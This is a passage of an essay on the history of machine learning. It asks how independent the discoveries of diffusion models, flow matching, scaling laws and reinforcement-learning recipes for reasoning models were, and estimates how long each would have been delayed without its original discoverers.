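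Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, completed the unification that November. They replaced the separate steps with a continuous process,

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

where f is a steady drift, w is a random walk and g sets its strength. The diffusion model has f = −½β(t)x and g = √β(t), while Song and Ermon's method has no drift and noise that keeps growing. A theorem from 1982 gives the process that runs backwards in time:

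dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

where w̄ is a random walk that runs backwards. The score is the only unknown, so a network trained by either method can supply it. Song and colleagues also derived a version with no randomness after the starting noise, which produces the same distribution of pictures. That version became important in 2022.

### How separate were the two routes?

The two derivations have little in common, which is good evidence that Song and Ermon did not adapt the diffusion model. But neither group was isolated. The 2015 paper lists score matching among earlier techniques, both groups worked at Stanford, and Song and Ermon had read the 2015 paper by the time they published.

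Song and Ermon called the diffusion model "not very scalable" because, they said, training required simulating thousands of steps. The method does not require this, though the 2015 team may have trained its networks that way. Many small Gaussian steps add up to one large one, so a computer can calculate any x_t directly as a·x₀ + s·e. The 2015 training objective was already a sum of terms that each need only the original picture and its noisy version at one step. Two of the people best placed to see the model's value had read about it and rejected it for a poor reason, much as Hinton first did with backpropagation.

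### Why did the 2015 paper have so little effect?

The pictures in the 2015 paper gave people little reason to adopt the method. Researchers now usually measure image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. The 2015 paper has no FID score because the measure dates from 2017.

Ho and colleagues compare their model with the 2015 one by the number of bits it takes to encode each colour value of a picture, where fewer is better. They list 5.40 bits for the 2015 model and 3.75 for their own, on a standard set of small photographs called CIFAR-10. The first number appears to be a mistake. In the 2015 paper, 5.4 is a log likelihood, where higher is better, and it covers all three colour values of a pixel in rescaled pictures. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, it works out at about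 4.2 bits. (Dividing by three gives 1.8. Undoing the rescaling, from a standard deviation of about 64 brightness levels, gives log₂ 64 − 1.8 = 4.2.)

This measure is a poor guide to how pictures look. One change to the training objective made Ho and colleagues' model slightly worse in bits, from 3.70 to 3.75, but improved its FID from 13.51 to 3.17. Their experiments with different objectives are more useful because they show roughly what the 2015 recipe could have achieved with a modern network.

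| Model | FID on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Song and Ermon, 2019 | 25.32 |
| Ho and colleagues, predicting the mean and spread | 23.69 |
| The same, with the spread fixed in advance | 13.22 |
| Predicting the noise, spread fixed | 13.51 |
| The same, with equal weight on every step | 3.17 |
| Song and colleagues, November 2020 | 2.20 |

The model with an FID of 23.69 is the closest to the 2015 recipe, and it already scored slightly better than Song and Ermon's. Keeping the spread fixed improved the score a lot. Predicting the noise didn't help by itself, but it worked very well with equal weights, which reduce the emphasis in training on pictures with hardly any noise. The model that scored 2.20 used Song and Ermon's kind of noise with a better network and a better way of generating pictures, so their 2019 method was also much better than its first results suggested.

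The network was a serious obstacle in 2015. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used a fairly simple convolutional network that used the noise level only in its final calculation. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, which processes a picture at several resolutions, with residual connections and self-attention. They fed the noise level into every residual block, encoding it with the same kind of sine waves that mark word positions in the transformer. Most of these parts did not exist in March 2015. Residual networks were introduced that December and the transformer in 2017.

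Computing power was a smaller obstacle, at least for small pictures. The CIFAR-10 model trained for 10.6 hours on hardware that Ho and colleagues compare to eight V100 GPUs, or about 85 GPU-hours. If a 2015 card was ten times slower, four of them would have needed about nine days. One such run was feasible, but dozens of trial runs would have been very slow. Larger pictures needed much more computing. One of the 2020 models for 256-by-256-pixel pictures trained for almost 13 days on the same hardware and took five minutes to generate 128 pictures.

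A rival method had no such problem. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, introduced GANs, which train two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell those pictures from real ones. Once trained, the generator makes a picture in a single pass. The two methods started out close. On handwritten digits, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues estimated a log likelihood of 317 bits for their diffusion model and 325 for a GAN, where higher is better. Many groups then spent years improving GANs, while hardly anyone did the same for diffusion models. In 2020, Ho and colleagues' diffusion model had an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, where lower is better. The best GAN in their comparison that also worked without category labels had 3.26. On larger pictures of churches, a GAN was still well ahead, with 3.86 to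 the diffusion model's 7.89.

The missing network parts, and to some extent slow computers, explain why diffusion models did not succeed in 2015 or 2016, but not the last two years of the wait, since researchers had all the important parts by 2018. The field then still needed somebody willing to spend months on the method even though, as Ho and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that it could produce high-quality pictures. ImageNet was in a similar position from 2010 to 2012.

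### How long would the field have waited for diffusion models?

Without the 2015 paper, Song and Ermon would still have published a closely related method in July 2019, at most four years and four months later. Adoption would have been delayed much less, as in Mendel's case, because few people used diffusion models before 2020. But Ho and colleagues built directly on the 2015 model, so the field would have had to reach good pictures through the score-based method, which might have taken up to a year longer.

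If Ho and colleagues had worked on something else, Song and Ermon would have been the most likely to make the breakthrough. They were already improving their method and published a follow-up in the same month as Ho and colleagues' paper. Song and colleagues set a record five months later, but they used ideas from that paper, so the gap doesn't show how long they would have taken without it. They would have had to find a better network themselves, though U-Nets and self-attention were already familiar. A delay of six months to two years seems reasonable, most likely about one year.

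### Three groups find the same shortcut

By 2022 diffusion models were famous, and it was well known that their main drawback was the large number of steps they needed. The version without randomness made it possible to use fewer steps. It follows a fixed path from noise to picture, and a computer can follow that path in a few large steps if it is nearly straight. So researchers could choose straight paths from the start instead of deriving them from a diffusion process.

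*Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu and Gong, 2022) presented this idea in September under the name rectified flow. *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* (Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 2022) presented it the same month as part of a more general theory, and *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) followed in October.

In the simplest version, x₀ is now the noise and x₁ the picture. The computer picks one of each and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

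x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

As t increases, the mixture moves towards the picture at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network v sees only the mixture and the time, and has to predict that velocity. As *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) writes it, training minimises the average of

‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Suppose a pixel moves at constant speed from −1 in the noise at t = 0 to 3 in the picture at t = 1. At t = 0.25 its value is 0 and its velocity is 4. Other pairs of noise and picture pass through 0 at the same time with different velocities, and the network learns the average velocity. To generate a picture, the computer starts from new noise and repeatedly adds the network's predicted velocity times a small time step.

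The formulas in the three papers are more alike than they look. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden minimise the average of |v|² − 2v·(x₁ − x₀) when the paths are straight. Expanding the square above gives the same expression plus |x₁ − x₀|², which does not depend on v, so the same network minimises both. Lipman and colleagues leave a small amount of noise σ_min in the finished picture, as *StocBench* (2026) explains. Their velocity is x₁ − (1 − σ_min)·x₀, which becomes x₁ − x₀ when σ_min is zero. *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2023) also finds that flow matching is equivalent to the first round of rectified flow training when the starting point is standard Gaussian noise.

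The groups took the idea in different directions:

- Liu and Gong wanted to connect any two collections of data, for instance to turn one kind of picture into another. They also repeated the training. The first network pairs each starting point with the result it leads to, and a second network trained on these pairs learns straighter paths. It could make good pictures in a single step.
- Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden allowed many ways of mixing x₀ and x₁, including curved ones, and proved that exactly one velocity minimises the objective.
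- Lipman and colleagues started from Gaussian noise and covered a family of paths that includes those of diffusion models. Their method made training on diffusion paths more stable, but straight paths trained faster and gave better results.

*Stochastic Interpolants* (2023), a later paper on the more general theory, showed that if the first network is perfect, training a second one straightens the paths but leads every starting point to the same picture as before. Liu and Gong's addition of repeated training therefore makes generation faster without making the pictures better.

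Later researchers treat the three papers as a multiple discovery. *Meta Flow Matching* (2024) describes the idea as "proposed independently in different works", and *Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) refers to "multiple concurrent works". These researchers use the method, but they may have inferred independence from the dates alone. The three papers are better evidence, because each has its own derivation, vocabulary and extensions, which would have been hard to produce within a few weeks of reading somebody else's preprint. Liu and Gong worked at the University of Texas at Austin, and Lipman's group at Meta and the Weizmann Institute, so the idea had no obvious way to travel between them, whereas two laboratories owned by Alphabet might have shared it.

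Credit has not followed the order of publication. *Meta Flow Matching* calls the whole idea flow matching, the name Lipman and colleagues used, while the paper on text-to-image generation calls it rectified flow. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes flow matching as similar to rectified flow.

Without any one of the three papers, the field would have had the basic method at most about a month later than it did. Even without two of them, the delay would have been less than two months. The field would mainly have lost a particular extension, such as Liu and Gong's repeated training.

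The number of people who had a reason to look for the idea best explains the contrast with 2015. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues offered a new way to generate pictures when GANs were new and exciting, and their results gave nobody a strong reason to switch. In 2022, many researchers were using diffusion models every day and wanted them to be faster, and they had known about the version without randomness since November 2020. But earlier work on diffusion had created that situation for the three groups, so if diffusion models had become popular a year later, all three papers might well have come later too.

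## Did scaling laws depend on the people who found them?

Unlike flow matching, which somebody had to invent, a scaling law is a measurement that anyone with enough computers can make by training networks of different sizes and plotting their errors. Several groups did so between the early 1990s and 2022. They agreed on the shape of the curve but not on some important numbers. The decision to bet millions of dollars on the curve depended on one company, OpenAI.

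### A straight line on log axes

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6. Nobody can predict every word of a text, so the loss has a floor, L∞, above zero. A scaling law for compute has the form

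L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the part above the floor by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving that part takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute.

Taking logarithms gives

log(L − L∞) = log a − α·log C

which is a straight line. A company can train a few small models cheaply, draw a line through the results and extend it to a model it has not yet paid for. OpenAI did this with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted the formula to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and shortly after training began it predicted the final loss accurately. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that such laws "de-risk investments in large models". No comparable forecast was available for attention or residual connections before somebody tried them.

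Scaling trends may not continue unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local fit to experiments, since different conditions can give different slopes. A low loss also doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do.

### Thirty years of learning curves

In the early 1990s Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs fitted curves of this kind to classifiers trained on small datasets, to predict how well they would do on large ones. Around the same time Amari, the Japanese pioneer of gradient descent, derived from theory that error should fall as a power of the number of training examples. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text.

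In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues thought Banko and Brill's earlier results followed a power law. Chen Sun and colleagues saw a similar trend but described it differently, reporting in 2017 that accuracy on images rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu did the first broad study. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, which took about 50 years of GPU time. They found power laws in all four fields, but the slopes were much shallower than theory had predicted. Ten times the data lowered the loss of a word-by-word language model by 14% and roughly halved the error on ImageNet. Better network designs reduced the error without making the slope steeper. For example, an LSTM and a recurrent network with Highway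 layers had almost exactly the same exponent, −0.066.

In 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a single formula relating a network's error to model size and data, which Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), presents as a law common to deep networks. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published OpenAI's measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, using transformers and adding compute as a variable. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the measurements with larger models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

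| Study | What they varied | Range | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues, early 1990s | Training examples | Small datasets | Small runs can predict large ones |
| Banko and Brill, 2001 | Words of text | Up to 1 billion | More text keeps helping |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Data, with the best model size for each amount | Factors of 100 to 1,000 in data | Power laws hold across four fields |
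| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | Data and model size together | Various datasets | One formula covers both |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Model size, data and compute | 768 to 1.5 billion weights, 22 million to 23 billion tokens | Spend most extra compute on a larger model |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Model size and data | 70 million to 16 billion weights | Increase both equally |

The best candidate for an independent multiple is the pair of papers by Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2019 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after they had completed their own work, and that it made similar predictions about model size and data. Rosenfeld's paper did not include Kaplan's compute law, but deriving it would have taken only a short step. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens,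 so anyone with a formula for the loss in terms of N and D could have set D = C/(6N) for a compute budget C and looked for the N with the lowest loss.

Baidu and OpenAI are weaker evidence of independent discovery, because Dario Amodei worked at both. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* reports a debate about which company came first. Amodei has recalled noticing at Baidu in late 2014 that speech recognition improved with more data, larger models and longer training. He co-wrote the 2016 paper on Baidu's speech system and later the OpenAI paper on scaling laws. Hestness and colleagues used the Baidu system in their experiments, and the OpenAI team cited their study as perhaps the closest to its own.

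### How to divide the compute

For a fixed amount of compute, C, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, so a company with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so each should be ten times larger. Their rule of thumb was 20 tokens per weight.

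GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per weight. By the DeepMind rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a model with about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and used about the same compute but trained on about a quarter as much data.

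The OpenAI paper contained a warning sign. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that, at around a trillion weights, their law for compute would start to predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They concluded that their laws must break down by then, and speculated that models might at that point have learned everything reliable in the text. The conflict arose because they had data growing slowly with compute. Their data law has loss falling as D^(−0.095). If data grow as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, loss falls as C^(−0.048). This is almost the same rate as the C^(−0.050) of the compute law, so the conflict nearly disappears.

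At first many people blamed the error on how OpenAI had lowered the learning rate during training. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a blog post from the week after the DeepMind paper, credits the new result mostly to better learning-rate schedules and a different optimizer. Later experiments contradicted the learning-rate explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) copied OpenAI's set-up and got an exponent for model size close to 0.88, OpenAI's figure before it adjusted for batch size. As *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) recounts, they traced the gap with DeepMind's result to three causes and, after correcting for these, reproduced that result even with a constant learning rate.

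One cause was the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for models of every size. At 20 tokens per weight, any model with fewer than about 80 million weights would have finished training before its warm-up ended, so small models seemed to need more data than they did. OpenAI also omitted the output layer from its compute figures and did not tune the optimizer separately for each model size.

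*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that OpenAI's way of counting weights was another cause. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave a cleaner curve. The table held 94% of the weights in one of their small models, which had two layers and lists of 128 numbers, but 5% in a model with 48 layers and lists of 1,600 numbers. The second model is 3,750 times larger than the first by OpenAI's count but only 228 times larger by the full count. If both were trained on 20 tokens per weight, OpenAI's count would give an exponent for model size of 0.60 instead of 0.50.

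These mistakes were easy to make. Diogo Almeida, who worked on language models at OpenAI and later called the problem a "bug", admits that he missed it too. The public correction took 26 months. OpenAI may have found the problem privately by then, since its decisions over the previous year already fitted DeepMind's result, according to the 2022 blog post. If so, the two labs made the correction independently, and only DeepMind published it.

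The DeepMind paper also needed a correction. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found a numerical error in one of its three fitting methods, and fixing it made that method's results agree with those of the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the result. But companies now often ignore the 20-token rule because a small model costs less to run for millions of users. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on almost 1,900 tokens per weight.

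### When do two laws count as one discovery?

Two groups can report different numbers for the same discovery. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that some of their constants depend on how they split text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Their exponent also differs from the one found by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, partly because the two groups fitted different formulas. OpenAI's exponent for loss against compute at a fixed batch size is 0.057, while Pearce and Song put DeepMind's at 0.155 to 0.178. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor, while Hoffmann and colleagues added one.

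Suppose a model has a loss of 2.7. With no floor and an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.41. With a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.155, the loss falls to 2.40, a difference too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. With a million times the compute, the first formula gives 1.35 and the second 1.82. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* makes the same point about the actual OpenAI and DeepMind laws, which are similar over a certain range and then diverge widely.

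The answer therefore depends on how we define the discovery. If it is the finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, several groups made it, and removing any one of them would have changed little. If it is the advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues reached different conclusions, and the field followed Kaplan's worse advice for two years. The advice still depends on the formula used. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that includes both earlier forms as special cases, and for the largest budgets its best ratio of data to model size differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100.

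### Who would have paid for GPT-3?

Baidu had the 2017 measurements but did not build a model of GPT-3's size until after OpenAI had done so. Betting on the trend was a separate step from measuring it, and it was expensive. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that computing for the whole project, including trial runs, cost $49 million, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million.

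OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company began with an almost religious belief that deep learning improves with scale. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* quotes him as then saying, "Then we got the scaling results". On this account, the results gave OpenAI a reason to keep scaling, which it already wanted to do. Another lab with the same results but without that belief might have spent the money on something else.

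Other companies were close to OpenAI in compute. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, used more than a third as much as GPT-3. But no other company is known to have finished a comparable general language model before GPT-3 came out. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish it for another year. Companies in South Korea, Israel, China and the United States produced more such models from May 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022.

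Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had started to scale up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 then gave the work an organisational push. DeepMind was therefore already scaling up language models before the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, but not independently of OpenAI, because Irving had just come from there. Gopher's date alone doesn't establish this early start. The final run took only 920 hours, and Meta went from the start of its project to a trained model in 78 days, so DeepMind could have begun after reading the GPT-3 paper.

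Seeing GPT-3 work was probably decisive for most of the others. Cottier judges that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, and lacked only an understanding of how useful such models were and how predictably they improved. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the later models. The GPT-3 paper alone was less persuasive. *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the time, describes "remarkably little interest from researchers" when the paper came out.

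Cottier estimates that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another group would have found either the laws or a model as capable as GPT-3 within about six months (90% interval of one to 18 months). That is plausible for the laws but seems too short for the model, since Gopher took seven months even with GPT-3 to learn from. He also guesses that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by about six months, which would move Gopher to 13 months after GPT-3. A delay of six months to two years seems reasonable, and it would probably have been about one year. Without OpenAI at all, the delay would have been longer, because DeepMind would also have lacked the experience Irving gained there.

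A much longer delay is unlikely because costs were falling. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of GPT-3's, partly because newer chips were up to six times more efficient. Each year, a company needed less faith in scale to try it. The first such model might also have been smaller and much cheaper if a group had measured correctly at the start how to divide compute between model size and data. With DeepMind's division, matching GPT-3 would have taken about a third of the compute.

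## How independent were the recipes for reasoning models?

Companies that built similar models after GPT-3 had a paper describing how OpenAI had made it. But OpenAI kept most of its method secret when it released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released models that roughly matched o1 and explained how they had trained them. Their recipes were very similar, and most of the parts had been public before o1. But both companies knew from o1 that a reasoning model was possible.

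### How the training works

Companies had used reinforcement learning on chatbots before, rewarding text that people liked. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* explains, people's preferences are subjective, whereas many problems in maths and programming have answers that can be verified. The recipe for a reasoning model makes use of this:

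1. Take a language model that has already trained on a large amount of text, and give it a problem with a known answer.
2. Let it write several solutions. They differ because the computer draws each token at random from the model's probabilities.
3. Have a program compare each final answer with the correct one, and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, run the code on a set of tests.
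4. Adjust the weights so that the solutions with correct answers become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with new problems.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any worked examples. The paper appeared in *Nature* after peer review.

For step 4, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each solution's reward rᵢ with those of the other solutions to the same problem:

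Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Aᵢ is the advantage of solution i. Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct one gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the weights more than a routine success on an easy one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

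An older method, PPO, uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from a half-finished solution. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory. Predicting the reward is also very hard, because a model that is reasoning at length may later correct what it wrote. Guo and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO was therefore convenient, but another group could have made a reasoning model without it.

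R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. If solutions in which the model checks its work are correct more often, they have positive advantages more often, and training makes checking more common.

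A higher length limit explains part of the growth in solution length, which DeepSeek attributes entirely to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200 the researchers raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The word "wait", which DeepSeek presents as a sign of a new way of reasoning, became much more frequent at about the same time, after step 8,000. The number of words such as "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold over training, but longer solutions contain more words of every kind.

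### What was public before o1?

In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford published STaR, the "self-taught reasoner". A language model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. STaR already had the loop of sampling, checking and training, but the explanations were short, the model had only 6 billion weights, and it learned only from successes.

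In 2023 OpenAI took a different approach, process supervision, which rewards each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a model to judge steps. When they used this model to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, they solved 78% of a sample of difficult maths problems. The Chinese recipes of 2025 did not use step-by-step grading.

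DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024 in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a maths model with 7 billion weights. In that paper a trained network supplied the rewards. The remaining idea was that a model can give better answers if it uses more computation on each one. In August 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, showed that on some problems a small model with extra computation could beat one 14 times its size.

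OpenAI's project had also leaked before the release. In July 2024 Reuters reported on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI, code-named Strawberry, which a source compared to STaR. So even a group that started work that summer may have known roughly what OpenAI was doing.

### From o1-preview to R1

| Date | Release | What outsiders could learn about the method |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | Reinforcement learning on long reasoning; a few complete examples |
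| November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | Its reasoning, visible to users |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI | The full recipe, data and code |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team | The weights and the model's reasoning |
| December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Its reasoning, visible to users |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | The recipe and the weights |
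| January 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | The recipe |

Tülu 3 differs from the others because its makers wanted a good general chatbot. They coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks the answers. They used it, with PPO, on maths problems and on instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. The training improved the model's scores but did not produce the long, self-correcting solutions of o1 and R1, so a group could have the main training method and still not have a reasoning model.

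DeepSeek's preview came only ten weeks after o1-preview, but this does not show that the work began before September. By the company's figures, the final training of R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and that of R1 took another 80 hours. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a smaller model, with 30 billion weights, but does not say when.

### Two similar recipes on the same day

The blogger morluto points out that Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as R1, 20 January 2025, and that R1 largely overshadowed it. Neither company could have copied the other's final recipe, so the two releases are the reasoning models' best candidate for a multiple discovery.

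| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 | o1, December 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in maths | Fixed rules check the final answer | A check of the final answer, partly by a trained model | Not published |
| Value model | None | None | Not published |
| Tree search | None | None | Not published |
| What a reward is compared with | The group's average, then divided by the spread | The group's average | Not published |
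| AIME 2024, % correct | 79.8 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500, % correct | 97.3 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces, percentile among human programmers | 96.3 | 94 | 96.6 |

Each company reported its own model's scores, and DeepSeek took those for o1 from OpenAI's reports. The AIME had 30 problems in 2024, so R1's lead over Kimi k1.5 is less than one problem. Unlike R1, Kimi k1.5 could also reason about pictures.

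Tree search explores many possible next steps, as chess programs do. After o1-preview appeared, many outsiders guessed that OpenAI was using tree search, step-by-step grading, or both. DeepSeek tried both and gave them up. Moonshot also decided against them. It dropped the value model too, because a wrong step can be useful if the model learns to recover from it, and DeepSeek's reason was much the same. Since many people expected something more complicated, the two groups probably reached the same simple recipe because it worked.

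But they were not working in isolation. Moonshot could have read about GRPO in the DeepSeekMath paper and seen the reasoning of DeepSeek's preview model from November on. Comparing rewards with an average is also a much older idea. The matching date is partly luck, too. The Chinese New Year holiday began a week later and may have brought the two releases together, as conference deadlines do with papers.

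The basic recipe produced R1-Zero, whose answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, trained it on a few thousand cleaned-up solutions and then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on examples. R1's writing was much better, but its AIME score was only 1.9 points higher, so almost all its skill in maths came from the part of the recipe that the two companies shared.

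### What did the later groups know?

A later group may know nothing of the earlier work. It may instead know only that somebody succeeded, have hints about the method, or have the earlier model's outputs to train on. Any of these three advantages makes its success weaker evidence that it would have succeeded alone.

No group that released a comparable model is known to have developed it without knowing about OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, and had also announced that o1 learned through reinforcement learning, improved with more training and more time to reason, and recognised and corrected its mistakes. These hints, which Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Qwen team all had, ruled out many other approaches. Google also had related work of its own. In July 2024 its AlphaProof system, which trained by reinforcement learning on proofs that a computer could check,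 had helped to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal level.

Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, helps a model much more than hints do. When DeepSeek tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47.0% on the AIME, while training on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions generated with DeepSeek's own reasoning models, brought it to 72.6%. If R1 had learned from o1 in the same way, its success would be little evidence of what DeepSeek could have done without OpenAI.

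In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. Bloomberg reported the same month that Microsoft was investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in autumn 2024.

DeepSeek told the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues concede that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. They say they did not intentionally include such answers.

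The denial is plausible as far as o1's reasoning is concerned. OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied it in full. DeepSeek also says the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released, and that R1-Zero was trained from that model without any worked examples. R1-Zero scored 77.9%. Other researchers soon got similar but smaller effects from reinforcement learning on small models, so the method works. But the cut-off date and the account of R1-Zero's training come from DeepSeek alone, and the company has not released its training data.

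The influence of answers from OpenAI's older models on R1 is harder to rule out. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and Guo and colleagues say the base model could produce plausible solutions because it had seen many examples of reasoning. Some of those examples may have come from GPT-4. R1 could therefore have benefited from OpenAI's work even if it was independent of o1's outputs.

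### Why the four months measure catching up

R1 came four months after o1-preview. It could have taken much longer without o1, because knowing that such a model was possible changed what other groups did. A research manager who has seen a method succeed will put more people and computers on it. Researchers who know that a solution exists will keep going after a failed experiment that would otherwise have made them give up.

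A constant hazard rate can illustrate how much the announcement of o1 could have shortened the wait for another reasoning model. Suppose that before o1 four groups were working towards a reasoning model, each with a success rate of 0.2 per year. The total rate is 0.8 per year, so the mean wait for the first success is 15 months. If the announcement raised the number of groups to ten and the rate of each to 0.3, the total rises to 3 per year and the mean wait falls to four months. These numbers are invented, but they show that a four-month gap after the announcement is compatible with a delay of 15 months without it.

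Knowing what each group was doing before September 2024 would settle the matter, but there is little evidence of it. DeepSeek had GRPO in February and was collecting text for its base model until July. The *Nature* paper credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewards for correct answers lead to long reasoning, and Junxiao Song with introducing rule-based rewards for maths, but gives no dates. R1 was close to an independent discovery if Wang and Guo had their result in August, but a very quick response to o1 if they had it in October. Dated code would show which it was, as it would for ResNet and the Highway network.

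### How far do open models trail closed ones?

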